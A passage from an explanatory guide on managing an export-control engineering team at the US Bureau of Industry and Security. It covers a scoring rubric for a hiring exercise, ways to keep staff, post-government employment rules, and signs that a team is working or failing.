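| Technical judgement | 5 | Sees that firmware is reversible and proposes a fix | Accepts the new figure as given |
| Recommendation | 4 | The minister can act on the first sentence | Lists options without choosing |
| Uncertainty | 3 | Separates what is known from what needs testing | Hedges everything, or nothing |
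| Clarity | 3 | A reader with no engineering training can follow it | Needs a glossary |

An engineer and a lawyer should mark each memo separately, without seeing the candidate's name, and then compare scores. How the points are spread across the criteria matters more than the total. A candidate with an engineering background who gets full marks on the first two criteria and few on the rest could do well working with a good writer, but a team of eight needs at least one person who scores well on all five.

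AI systems can now do this exercise easily, so a candidate who takes it home may submit the AI's judgement instead of their own. The manager can supervise the exercise, or allow AI and then spend ten minutes asking the candidate what would change their recommendation. Neither version shows whether the candidate can persuade three other departments, so the manager needs to ask references about that.

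### Giving people a reason to stay

Matt Borman, the former BIS official, said the bureau recruits people with its mission and the chance to meet leaders in government and industry. "You get a lot more responsibility a lot sooner," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily.

A manager can make that promise only if senior officials let staff use their judgement. According to CSIS's critique, BIS's leaders have told staff not to maintain contact with private industry and have limited travel to discuss controls with other governments. If so, the bureau has taken away part of what it used to offer in place of a higher salary. Cutting off contact with industry also makes engineers less useful, since they learn about new products partly by talking to the people who build them.

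Managers can help keep these specialists at little cost by letting engineers present their own analysis to the minister and by paying for them to spend a week each year in a fab or data centre.

### Moves between government and industry

Some specialists will still leave government for law firms. Chris Chamberlain, who worked on BIS's controls on chipmaking equipment, joined Morrison Foerster in July 2025 and has since advised on chip-industry mergers and on AI data-centre projects across Asia (Morrison Foerster, *MoFo National Security Partner and Former U.S. Department of Commerce Senior Advisor*, 2026). Aaron Amundson made a similar move to Latham & Watkins after nearly two decades in government (Latham & Watkins, *Former US Commerce Department Bureau of Industry and Security Leader Joins Latham*, 2025). Greenberg Traurig hired Joe Bartlett, a former deputy under secretary at BIS, in July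 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

A former official can help clients comply with a rule because they know why it was written that way. The drawback is that they also know which weaknesses in the rule worried its drafters. Government also benefits from hiring from industry, because an engineer who has designed a chip to fit under a limit knows how the next company will do it.

In 2026 two former federal prosecutors announced that they were opening an export-controls law firm in Washington, as Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop* reported. They had spent years on such work at the Justice and Commerce departments. This is lawful and common, and the rules for people in their position are fairly detailed:

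- They may never represent a client before the government in a specific case, such as a prosecution or a licence application, that they worked on personally and substantially as officials.
- For two years, they may not do so in specific cases that were under their official responsibility during their last year in government.
- Former officials above a certain pay level may not lobby their old department for a client for one year.
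- Bar rules add limits on taking related cases, and they must keep government secrets and companies' licensing data confidential.

The lifetime ban covers only cases with named parties, so it doesn't apply to general regulations. An engineer who helps write a limit on chip speed can therefore leave and advise a chip designer on that limit, as long as they don't share confidential information. Closing this gap completely would make recruitment harder, since few engineers would take a government job that barred them from their own industry afterwards. A narrower rule might bar people for six months from advising on a regulation they drafted.

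Officials who are discussing a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect it. New officials generally stay out of cases involving their former employer for a year, which can leave a small team short-staffed. If three of a team's eight engineers had recently come from Nvidia, only five could work on its applications, so it makes sense to recruit from several companies.

The way an agency makes decisions also affects what former officials can sell. According to CSIS's critique, the only reliable way to get action on a licence is for a senior company official to meet the under secretary personally. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Kessler tells companies to call him, according to TTNews. Clients will pay for contacts where licensing works this way, but they have more reason to pay for someone who understands the chip if decisions depend on the engineering.

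### Signs that a team is working or failing

An agency's output alone is a poor guide to whether it needs more staff. In her July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. But she also cited reports that the bureau had declined to list more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks. If those reports are right, leaders chose not to act on their analysts' work, perhaps to protect the trade truce with China, and hiring more analysts would not have changed the result.

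These signs say more about the team itself:

| Subject | Working | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Engineers compare a new chip with the limits within days | The team learns from the press that a company has designed around a rule |
| Mistakes | Reviewers find most errors before publication | Companies find them afterwards |
| Delays | The manager knows the oldest open case and who has it | The manager knows only the average for finished cases |
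| Disagreement | An engineer's written objection gets a written answer | Colleagues start formal disputes to see the documents |
| Absence | At least two people can do every task | One resignation stops a whole type of case |

A manager can also check once a year whether the team would keep its knowledge if people left. One way is to give a new employee the file on a difficult decision from two years ago and ask them to explain why the team decided as it did. If they have to phone someone who has left to find out, the team should start writing down its reasons, beginning with the cases that only one person still remembers.
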